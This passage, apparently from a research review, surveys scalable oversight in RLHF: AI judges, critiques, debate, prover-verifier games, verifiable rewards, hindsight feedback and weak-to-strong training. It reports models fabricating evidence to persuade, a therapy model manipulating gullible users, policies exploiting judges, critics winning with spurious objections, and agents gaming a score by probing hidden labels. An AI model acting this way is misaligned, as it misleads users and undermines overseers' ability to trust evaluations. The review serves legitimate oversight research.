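The judge in the main experiment could solve 93% of the problems by itself, yet it accepted most wrong answers. Telling it to recompute the answer left the false positive rate at 72%, but requiring it to write down its own answer before using the one it was judging lowered the rate to 1.2%. The ability to judge an answer is therefore not enough if the judge relies on the solution it is given. Writing down an answer first requires a judge that can solve the task, and it made the smallest judge slightly worse on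 programming problems.

AI judges can also reward tricks on tasks without an answer key. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a larger model as the gold standard. When a policy was trained against a small Qwen3 judge, that judge's scores rose quickly, but the larger model's scores rose only a little. Another policy, trained against a judge that compares pairs of answers, learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met, which could make a rival answer look incomplete.

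### How persuasive models can be

In all these experiments, persuasion was a side effect of seeking approval. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) directly rewarded a model for shifting a receiver's belief. With stubborn receivers on one set of test cases, the model fabricated about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. It also used false information more often with stubborn receivers than with neutral ones. RLHF doesn't normally reward changing minds, but it comes close when evaluators have to decide whether to believe an argument they can't check.

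Current models can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and world championship debaters, who could prepare in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even after experts had practised against the system that beat them.

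The AI's advantage over the experts seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system that had to write at human speed and length. The amount of information would be a particular problem for evaluators with a time limit. At the pace of the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study, an evaluator could check about one sentence in three minutes.

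The persuasion experiments show that a model can be very convincing, which makes it more dangerous to reward convincing answers. They don't show that ordinary training produces misleading answers, because they didn't test RLHF and the models may have persuaded people with true information.

### Misleading evaluators without intending to

A rising false positive rate shows that training has made a model's errors more misleading, but not that the model intends to deceive anyone. Intent would require the model to represent a claim as false and to make the claim because the evaluator would believe it.

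The reading experiment gives little support for intent in this sense. For most questions, the policy had too little text to determine the answer, so it could not have been hiding it. The policy did invent evidence, but training would reward this whether or not the policy represented the evidence as invented. The failed probe is inconclusive, because the policy may have had no internal sign of deception or the probe may have been too weak to find one.

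The shop experiment comes closer, since the assistant contradicted data it had been given. Liang and colleagues define "effective intent" as the outcome that a system's behaviour prioritises, and by that definition the assistant intended to please customers at the expense of the truth. But their own index suggests indifference to the truth more than lying, because the assistant's claims depended less on its beliefs after RLHF. A habitual liar's claims would still depend on its beliefs, since it has to keep track of the truth to say the opposite.

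Williams and colleagues looked for intent in the reasoning their therapy model wrote in a hidden scratchpad before it answered. They gave the model two versions of the same user, one gullible and one independent. With the gullible user, the model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and it often expressed a willingness to manipulate them for their own benefit. Openly harmful motives were rare. The researchers are reluctant to conclude much from this, because earlier studies found that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. The model's different treatment of the two users doesn't prove intent either, because the ratings had rewarded it.

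A misleading answer does the same harm to the person using it whether or not the model intended to mislead. Intent matters more for predicting what a model will do when the evaluator can check its work. A model that has only picked up a persuasive style should keep that style and make the same errors whether or not it expects a check, while a model that misleads deliberately should become more accurate when it expects one. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions with and without a hint that the evaluator knows the answer, but Wen and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

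## Helping evaluators with critiques, evidence and debate

Before evaluators choose, developers can have a model critique each output, collect evidence about its claims, or debate another model in front of them. This help restores a correct comparison only if the correct answer then wins more than 50% of the time. In the hard-task example, evaluators gave correctness a weight of 0.1 and polish a weight of 0.5, so the correct answer won 40% of comparisons. If an aid raised the weight of correctness to 0.4, the correct answer would win 47.5%. With β at 0.5, training would still raise the odds of the wrong answer, but by a factor of 1.2 instead of 2.2. If the aid raised the weight to 0.6, the correct answer would win 52.5%, and the same training would raise the odds of the correct answer.

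### Critiques

Checking whether a reported flaw is real is usually easier than finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used this idea to help people review summaries of one aspect of a text. They trained a language model on human-written critiques and showed reviewers up to eight of the model's critiques for each summary. Reviewers, who had no time limit, found about 50% more flaws with the model's help.

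Some of those flaws could have been imaginary, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw. Reviewers found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who planted the flaws considered 71% of assisted reviewers' critiques and 73% of unassisted reviewers' critiques valid, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the others.

OpenAI later applied the method to code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4 and trained with RLHF. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, then rated critiques partly on whether they caught those bugs. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than other contractors did when they reviewed the same kind of code. Those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review.

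McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the critic had selected the answers in the first group. Selecting suspicious answers is still useful, since developers can't have people recheck everything.

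### Invented flaws

Critic models also report flaws that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that a critic making more claims catches more real bugs but also invents more. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced reviews about as complete as the model's own. These reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's but more than those written by contractors working alone.

A simple model shows how much invented flaws matter in a comparison. Suppose a critic reports the flaw in the wrong answer with probability h, and reports a convincing but false flaw in the correct answer with probability f. The evaluator rejects an answer with a reported flaw. If both answers have one, or neither does, the evaluator falls back on polish and is right 40% of the time. Then

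P(correct choice) = h(1 − f) + 0.4 × [hf + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

With h at 45% and f at 20%, the evaluator is right 57% of the time. If f is also 45%, the evaluator is right only 45% of the time, which is worse than a coin flip. A critic therefore needs to be much more likely to fault the wrong answer than the correct one. Counting the real bugs it catches is not enough to measure this, because the count leaves out how often it faults correct answers.

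Both projects also tested critiques directly on comparisons, with disappointing results. Saunders and colleagues, who had started with comparisons, found that human-written critiques made evaluators significantly more accurate, but model-written critiques gave only small improvements that could have been due to chance. However, they measured accuracy against the verdict of five unassisted people, so a critique that exposed an error all five had missed could not count as improving accuracy.

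McAleese and colleagues took difficult programming problems and paired a solution that passed the official tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. Model-written critiques of both solutions didn't help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at each. They used an early critic, and current models may well do better. Still, the evidence that critiques help human evaluators is much stronger for finding flaws in a single output than for choosing between two.

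A critic can help only with flaws that it can both recognise and explain. Saunders and colleagues found that their models could sometimes tell that a summary was poor without being able to say why, and they saw no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. McAleese and colleagues found that critics could also catch planted bugs that a separate classifier, trained to detect them, had missed. On the 10% of cases where the classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

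### Evidence and routing

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues combined people with an AI rater. The AI rater splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations as evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. They measured confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict.

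The AI rater was more accurate than people overall, but less accurate than people when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people therefore produced about 30 more correct verdicts than using the AI rater alone. The table gives accuracy on all 1,918 sentences.

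| Who gives the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people deciding the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

Jain and colleagues picked the 62% cutoff because it gave one of the best results on the same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones. A range of other cutoffs also beat the AI rater alone. Passing sentences to people when the AI rater is unsure works here because its confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences that were difficult for the AI.

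### Why showing the verdict backfired

To find out which information helps most, Jain and colleagues split raters into ten groups. One group worked without AI help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. On the uncertain sentences, only one group did significantly better than the raters without AI help (73.3% against 69.3%). That group saw the search results and quoted evidence, but no reasoning, verdict or confidence score.

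Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on them too much. When the AI was right, these raters were right up to 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters, who were right 61.5% of the time. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the losses offset much of the gain. Showing the AI's confidence score didn't solve the problem, even though the score was low on all these sentences and the instructions warned that the AI could be wrong.

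A likely cause is that a verdict gives raters a reason to stop checking, and an explanation makes a wrong verdict seem well founded. Raters who see only quotations have to decide for themselves what the evidence supports, and the quotations can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Raters who saw only evidence did as well as unassisted raters when the AI was wrong, and better when it was right (79.3% against 71.3%).

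Over-reliance on the AI particularly undermines routing, which sends people the uncertain sentences because they judge those better than the AI does. If people copied the AI's verdicts, overall accuracy would return to 87.7%.

The benefit of evidence also faded as raters gained practice. In a later round, unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. On the uncertain sentences, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the AI's full output with its confidence score made raters less accurate. The raters had improved while the AI rater had stayed the same, so its evidence helped them less and following its verdict was more likely to lead them to a wrong answer.

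Practice may also explain part of the earlier gain from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the unassisted raters came from the first round and the assisted raters from a later round open to people who had already taken part. In the final round, routing reached 90.3% with practised raters and no assistance.

All these results come from human evaluators, but the evaluators judged single sentences. To use the method to compare two whole answers, developers would have to combine many of these judgments.

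### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for different answers to the same question, and an evaluator picks the winner. Each debater writes an argument, reads the other's and replies, usually for a fixed number of rounds. If one answer is wrong, the opposing debater is capable enough to find the flaw and is rewarded for pointing it out, so the evaluator doesn't have to find it. This is meant to make telling the truth the best way to win.

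Debate suits RLHF because evaluators already choose between two outputs, and debate gives each output an advocate. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the evaluator may ask questions. In the standard version, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so an evaluator who always trusts the consultant is right 50% of the time. This makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat.

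Early experiments on debate had mixed results, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues recount in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). In the first ones, people argued and judged questions from the reading test QuALITY, and debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve accuracy. A later project found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 took their place. Khan and colleagues then had more success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which used both human and AI judges. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judges couldn't read it themselves. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts.

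In that setting, debate can work simply by giving the evaluator missing information. If the side defending the wrong answer quotes a misleading passage, the other side can quote the passage that corrects it, and a tool confirms that both quotations are genuine. This would help with partial observability, but an evaluator who can see everything and still can't follow a proof needs a different kind of help.

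The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues used only AI judges and covered nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, though the judge did better still when it could read the text itself. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate had little or no advantage over the judge's own answer.

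Kenton and colleagues also let the model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to RLHF. A judge listening to a single consultant was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge accepted a correct choice slightly less often but rejected a wrong one much more often. This is better for training overall, because accepting wrong answers reinforces them.

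### Debate with human evaluators

The best recent evidence from human participants comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Participants picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

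Debate raised evaluators' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). If accuracy were the same on every question, the majority of a large enough set of labels would favour the wrong answer at 41.3% accuracy and the right one at 57.6%. Even at 57.6%, developers would need about 43 times as many labels as they would from evaluators who never make mistakes.

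The improvement is encouraging but uncertain. The five experiments had 507 human judgements in total, only about a hundred each, and the result is moderately significant (p = 0.028). The design also partly explains the low starting point. Evaluators who knew the subject better would have fewer false beliefs for a debate to correct.

Carro and colleagues also pooled several people's judgements with a weighted vote, and accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. But when judges discussed the question in panels without diverse members, those who were alone or outnumbered in holding the right answer abandoned it more often than those who were alone or outnumbered in holding the wrong answer corrected it.

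Debate helped AI judges less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both already answered most questions correctly without debate, so there was less for debate to correct. Debate doesn't always help people either. In one of the ten groups in Jain and colleagues' study, raters saw the AI's arguments for and against a sentence's accuracy side by side. They were no more accurate than unassisted raters, and may have ignored both arguments.

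### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that separates these successes from the failures. They used AI judges on programming problems and logic puzzles, and the judges had access to all the information. One model, the proposer, offers a solution. A critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. In the baseline, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

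The table shows how much debate improved the judge's verdicts, on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. The last two columns, from a review of debate transcripts, give the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did its own checking.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain (points) | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, judged by 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
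| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B, judged by 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, judged by Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The critic didn't have this advantage in the other two. The judges in those two pairings also checked less after a critic had spoken, and summarised its opinion as if it were testimony. Even a good critic couldn't have helped a judge much who never tested its claims.

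The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone wasn't enough. The critic has to know something that the judge doesn't. This also explains why adding a second consultant, which gave the judge more advocacy but no independent check, didn't close the gap on code.

In the three successful pairings, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges who saw only that statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases, so a single critique would do almost as well and use fewer resources.

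Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Neither part of the condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show what happens when a good critic is paired with a judge that doesn't check, or a poor critic with one that does. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's prompt. In the first pairing, it fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Developers can measure both parts of the condition before using debate on a new task, but only where they have gold labels.

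### Training by debate

Unlike Elasky and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the judge's verdicts, using competition-style mathematics problems. The same model played both solver and critic, and a weaker, frozen judge voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

Without a critic, the policy exploited the judge and lost accuracy, as described earlier. With one, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy held on to its gains. At its best, the policy solved 74.7% of new problems with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% with verifiable rewards from an answer key. Debate therefore recovered

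(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the gap to verifiable rewards. In absolute terms this is only about two percentage points. The stability may be worth more in practice, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced, but they also ruled out full explanations of subtle errors, which might have helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will probably lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the players.

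This happens because the critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In one version, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode that instruction, and by the end the critic rarely conceded that a solution was correct. In a similar project, Wells and colleagues (2026) also found that the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

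Rewarding the critic for honesty wasn't an easy alternative. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for persuading the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. The same model quickly learned to classify solutions accurately when it gave the verdict itself, so convincing the judge seems to be the hard part. This resembles the failures in Elasky and colleagues' study, where judges made poor use of what the critic said.

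More debate helped when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to 50 words. Letting the solver reply to the critique brought the weaker judge's accuracy almost up to that of the normal judge with a single critique. A reply made no difference with the normal judge, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' results.

Kenton and colleagues also had the judge, without a critic's help, compare two solutions instead of rating one. The policy learned to exploit this judge even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Comparing outputs therefore doesn't prevent this exploitation by itself.

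All of these results come from an AI judge and mathematics problems, where a final answer is either right or wrong. On questions without a clearly right or wrong answer, the judge may be less able to distinguish a sound objection from a merely persuasive one.

### Errors that neither side can locate

Debate assumes that the honest side can point to the flaw in a wrong argument. The obfuscated arguments problem arises when a debater builds an argument with many steps, at least one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates this with the question of whether a large number is prime.

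Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent can learn from a fast test that the number isn't prime, but under the simplest rules it has to choose one claim to challenge. Finding the false one means factoring the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. A random choice would succeed one time in 1,000.

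In prover-estimator debate, the opponent instead estimates the probability that each claim is true. It can assign 99.9% to every range, which is as accurate as anyone could be without factoring the number. Together, these estimates imply that about one claim is false, which is enough to reject the argument. In the simplified case the paper analyses, a debater who keeps hiding the error can make each estimate wrong by at most 1/q², where q is the number of claims. The errors in all q estimates therefore add up to at most 1/q, or 0.1% for 1,000 claims.

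This is a mathematical result about idealised debaters, so it doesn't establish that trained models would estimate such probabilities well. The experiments on debates about code, puzzles and competition problems don't establish this either, because their arguments are short enough for a critic to point to a specific mistake.

Oversight also becomes harder as the capability gap between the overseer and the system widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, with both sides measured by Elo ratings, as in chess. In one setup, trusted models oversee a stronger model, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. With a gap of 400 points in general capability, the estimated success rate of this process in debate is 51.7%, and it is lower when the overseen systems are stronger. In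 chess, a player with a 400-point lead wins about 91% of the time, so the overseer does much better than its rating alone would suggest. But a method that fails almost half the time can't serve as the only safeguard. The estimate comes from games between AI models, and the equivalent gap for a human evaluator is unknown.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can train the model to write outputs that are easier to check, instead of helping the evaluator with difficult ones. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) train three kinds of model in turn. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover earns one for wrong solutions that fool it. The next verifier also trains on the sneaky solutions,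 which makes it harder to fool.

During training, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became more resistant to misleading solutions. When people with limited time checked the helpful prover's solutions, they were more accurate on those from later in training, although only the small verifier had checked solutions during training. A solution that a small model can check seems to be easier for a hurried person to check too.

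People also became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same procedure produced a model that was better at misleading them. Developers would release only the helpful prover, but training it requires knowing which solutions are correct. The method can therefore directly restore correct comparisons only on tasks with gold labels. On other tasks, it helps only if the model keeps its clear style and that style makes errors easier to see.

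## Training signals that do not rely on comparing outputs

If evaluators can't tell which output is better, even with critiques or a debate to help them, developers can instead reward the policy for matching an answer key, for example, or for giving advice that turns out well. People still have to write the answer key or decide what counts as turning out well, so these methods help when people find that easier than comparing outputs.

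### Answer keys, tests and proof checkers

With a verifiable reward, an automatic check takes the evaluator's place. The policy writes several attempts at the same problem, and a program compares each final answer with an answer key or runs each piece of code against a set of tests. An attempt that passes earns 1 and one that fails earns 0. Yang and colleagues describe a widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation, that converts these rewards into a score for each attempt:

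advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the policy learns nothing from that problem.

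A program can provide the reward for tasks whose results it can check, such as maths problems with a known answer, code and formal proofs. Persuasive writing does not affect whether an answer matches the key, but the key usually covers only the final answer. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a solution with a faulty derivation earned the full reward if its final answer matched the key. The gap between the reward on training problems and the reward on new ones was also larger after training on the key than after training on an AI judge. The reward on training problems can therefore overstate what the policy has learned, even when the key has no errors.

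Test suites miss more errors, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. Suppose a policy writes a correct program 30% of the time and a wrong one that passes the tests 5% of the time. Both get the same reward, so training raises both in proportion. Once nearly every program passes, about 14% of them are wrong. On a harder problem, where the policy starts with 2% correct programs and 5% wrong ones that pass, about 71% would end up wrong. The reward in the programming experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, which covered only the two easiest tests, had the same weakness.

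Even a carefully built automatic score can have many gaps. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The agents' score depended on how well the trained model predicted hidden gold labels. On the coding task, the model was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, but the agents wrote and ran tests for them instead. On the maths task, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. They also worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

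The researchers had removed the labels from the agents' workspace and had not predicted any of these tricks. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The agents found them while trying to raise their score, without having been trained on it. Training on the score would reinforce whatever raised it.

A proof checker leaves the least room for this, because it checks every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the written theorem, as the dispute over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof showed. They also have to decide whether the theorem was worth proving.

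### Criteria written in advance

A medical question rarely has an answer key, but a doctor may be able to list what a good answer should contain. The doctor writes this list, called a rubric, before seeing any output and gives each item a weight. A judge then marks which items an output meets, and the reward is the total weight of those items.

Suppose a patient asks whether to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. The rubric might give 5 points for warning about bleeding, 3 for suggesting a safer painkiller and 2 for telling the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist. An answer without the warning gets at most 5 points out of 10, however polished it is. The expert can spend an hour writing the rubric, because the judge can apply it to thousands of outputs.

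Even an expert can leave something out, so an answer that meets all three items but recommends a dangerous dose would score 10. The judge can also make mistakes, for instance by giving 5 points to an answer that mentions bleeding but calls the risk negligible. The AI judges in Wang's and Zhou's experiments accepted fluent but wrong solutions to school maths problems, and scoring items separately doesn't prevent the same mistake on each one.

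Sometimes the criteria are at fault even though the judge applies them correctly. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, criteria based on values such as social harmony made small models slightly more sycophantic, and a more accurate judge wouldn't have prevented that.

A rubric requires someone who knows what a good answer contains. Doctors know this for an established treatment, but nobody does for an open research question. Rubrics therefore help least with the tasks that evaluators find hardest to judge.

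### Feedback after the outcome

An evaluator who rates advice as soon as it arrives has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which evaluators still choose the better of two conversations, but only after seeing a simulated outcome of each.

In a simulated shop, a customer who needs a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, asks an assistant about three products and then buys one or none. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates the result, for instance that the new television doesn't have an 8K screen. The evaluator gives feedback only after this simulation. Developers can leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt so that the assistant's claims can't affect the simulated facts.

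Suppose a customer wants a television with an 8K screen, and none of those on sale has one. A suitable purchase at the best price is worth 1, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the assistant falsely claims that one model has the screen and the customer is 90% sure it's true, the customer expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase and is worth 0, so immediate feedback rewards the false claim. In hindsight the purchase is worth −1, so the honest answer scores higher.

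The researchers trained Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, using 10,000 training comparisons for each task. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model served as both evaluator and world model, so no people gave feedback during training. In the shopping task, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but pushed the true value of customers' decisions below zero, while training on simulated hindsight raised both.

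Two hundred people then shopped with an assistant trained in one of the two ways. Regret was measured by whether buyers would return the item.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

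Chance can't plausibly explain the differences in the last three rows. The first row shows that customers' immediate ratings would have given a developer no reason to prefer the better assistant. The study covered only ten scenarios with prewritten answers, but the effects of training carried over to other tasks. On a set of hallucination tests, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training and fell to 0.43 after training on immediate feedback.

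The method depends on accurate simulated outcomes, which are easy to produce for a shop where the researchers have specified every product's features. If a world model gave a television without an 8K screen an 80% chance of having one, buying it would appear to be worth 0.6, and the false claim would win again. The assistant's claims couldn't raise the world model's estimate, but the assistant could learn to steer customers towards products the world model overrates.

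Liang and colleagues also expect a simple simulation to miss some consequences of longer processes with many stages. Someone would have to understand those consequences for a medical treatment or policy change well enough to check the world model.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalisation involves training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels and relying on it to outperform that supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI with small models in place of human evaluators. They trained a small model on gold labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They also trained the strong model on gold labels. As in sandwiching, they measured how much of a performance gap the method recovered, in this case the gap between the weak model and the strong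 model trained on gold labels.

Across 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when it learned from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2. Adding a term to the loss that encourages confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were particularly poor for predicting preferences between ChatGPT's answers, which is what a reward model has to do in RLHF. No method worked consistently in every setting.

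Burns and colleagues think a model can outperform its supervisor because it already represents the relevant concept, such as whether code does what the user asked. The supervisor's labels then only have to point to that concept, and whether they do depends on the kind of errors they contain. Suppose 80% of the labels are right. If the errors are random, no general rule fits the labels better than the truth, which fits 80% of them. But if every polished wrong answer fools the supervisor, the rule "predict what the supervisor would believe" fits 100% of the labels, so training favours that rule over the truth.

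The strong model can learn to reproduce its supervisor's mistakes only if it can predict them. Burns and colleagues warn that this may have been hard for their models, whose training did little to teach them how a much weaker model goes wrong. Future models will probably represent human behaviour well, because they learn from so much human writing, so imitating human evaluators' errors may be easier for them than imitating the weak model's errors was in these experiments.

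Spurious correlations in the data can also prevent a strong model from outperforming its supervisor, as Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) show in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* Their example is telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, with a few exceptions. If the exceptions make up the same share of the weak model's training data as of the data it labels, the strong model always outperforms the weak one, given enough labels. If the shares differ, the strong model may not do better even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink as the gap between the shares grows.

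The proof covers a simplified regression problem, though experiments on real classification tasks support its conclusion. Liu and colleagues also found that retraining the strong model on the examples where it is most confident partly remedies the problem. The warning applies to RLHF because developers often have reliable labels only for easy tasks, where misleading outputs may be much rarer than on the hard tasks they care about.

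*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 theoretical paper, gives two further conditions for success: the weak supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, and training must stop before the strong model fits the supervisor's errors.

Recent results are much better, at least for small models. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' project, agents used a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter strong model, mainly to predict preferences between chat answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

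The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but not code. One of the leading methods, tested on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, improved the result by only half a point, which could be noise.

The search itself also depended on gold labels, because the agents received a score based on them after every submission. Developers couldn't run this search on a task that nobody can label correctly. They would have to find a method on other tasks and hope it also works on the one they can't label.

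### Labels from the model's own consistency

Developers can also let the model label the data itself, without a supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) describes an algorithm called internal coherence maximisation, which searches for labels that fit together well according to the pretrained model.

The search starts with a few examples, typically eight, that have random labels. At each step, the algorithm picks an example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the other labels. It then resolves any contradictions, such as labels that make A better than B and also B better than A, and scores the whole set:

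score = α × sum of log P(label given all other labels) − number of contradictions

α sets the balance between the two terms. The algorithm keeps a change that raises the score, and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on. It can also return to earlier labels and correct them. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. After the search, developers train the model on the resulting labels.

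The next table compares the accuracy of Llama models trained on these labels with that of the same models trained on other labels.

| Task | Model's own labels | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person per pair) |
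| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (gold) |

Human evaluators were right only 60% of the time on the blog posts, so the model's own labels recovered an ability that the evaluators lacked.

The researchers also used a version of the method to label 5,000 pairs of outputs with the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on them, and trained an assistant against it. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Another reward model produced these scores, so they are weaker evidence of quality than the accuracy figures in the table.

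The method can find only concepts that are salient to the model, meaning those it readily uses to interpret the examples. To show this, Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a set of poem pairs in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better. The model could not infer this preference and did no better than chance. Developers who want a model to apply an unusual preference have to specify it.

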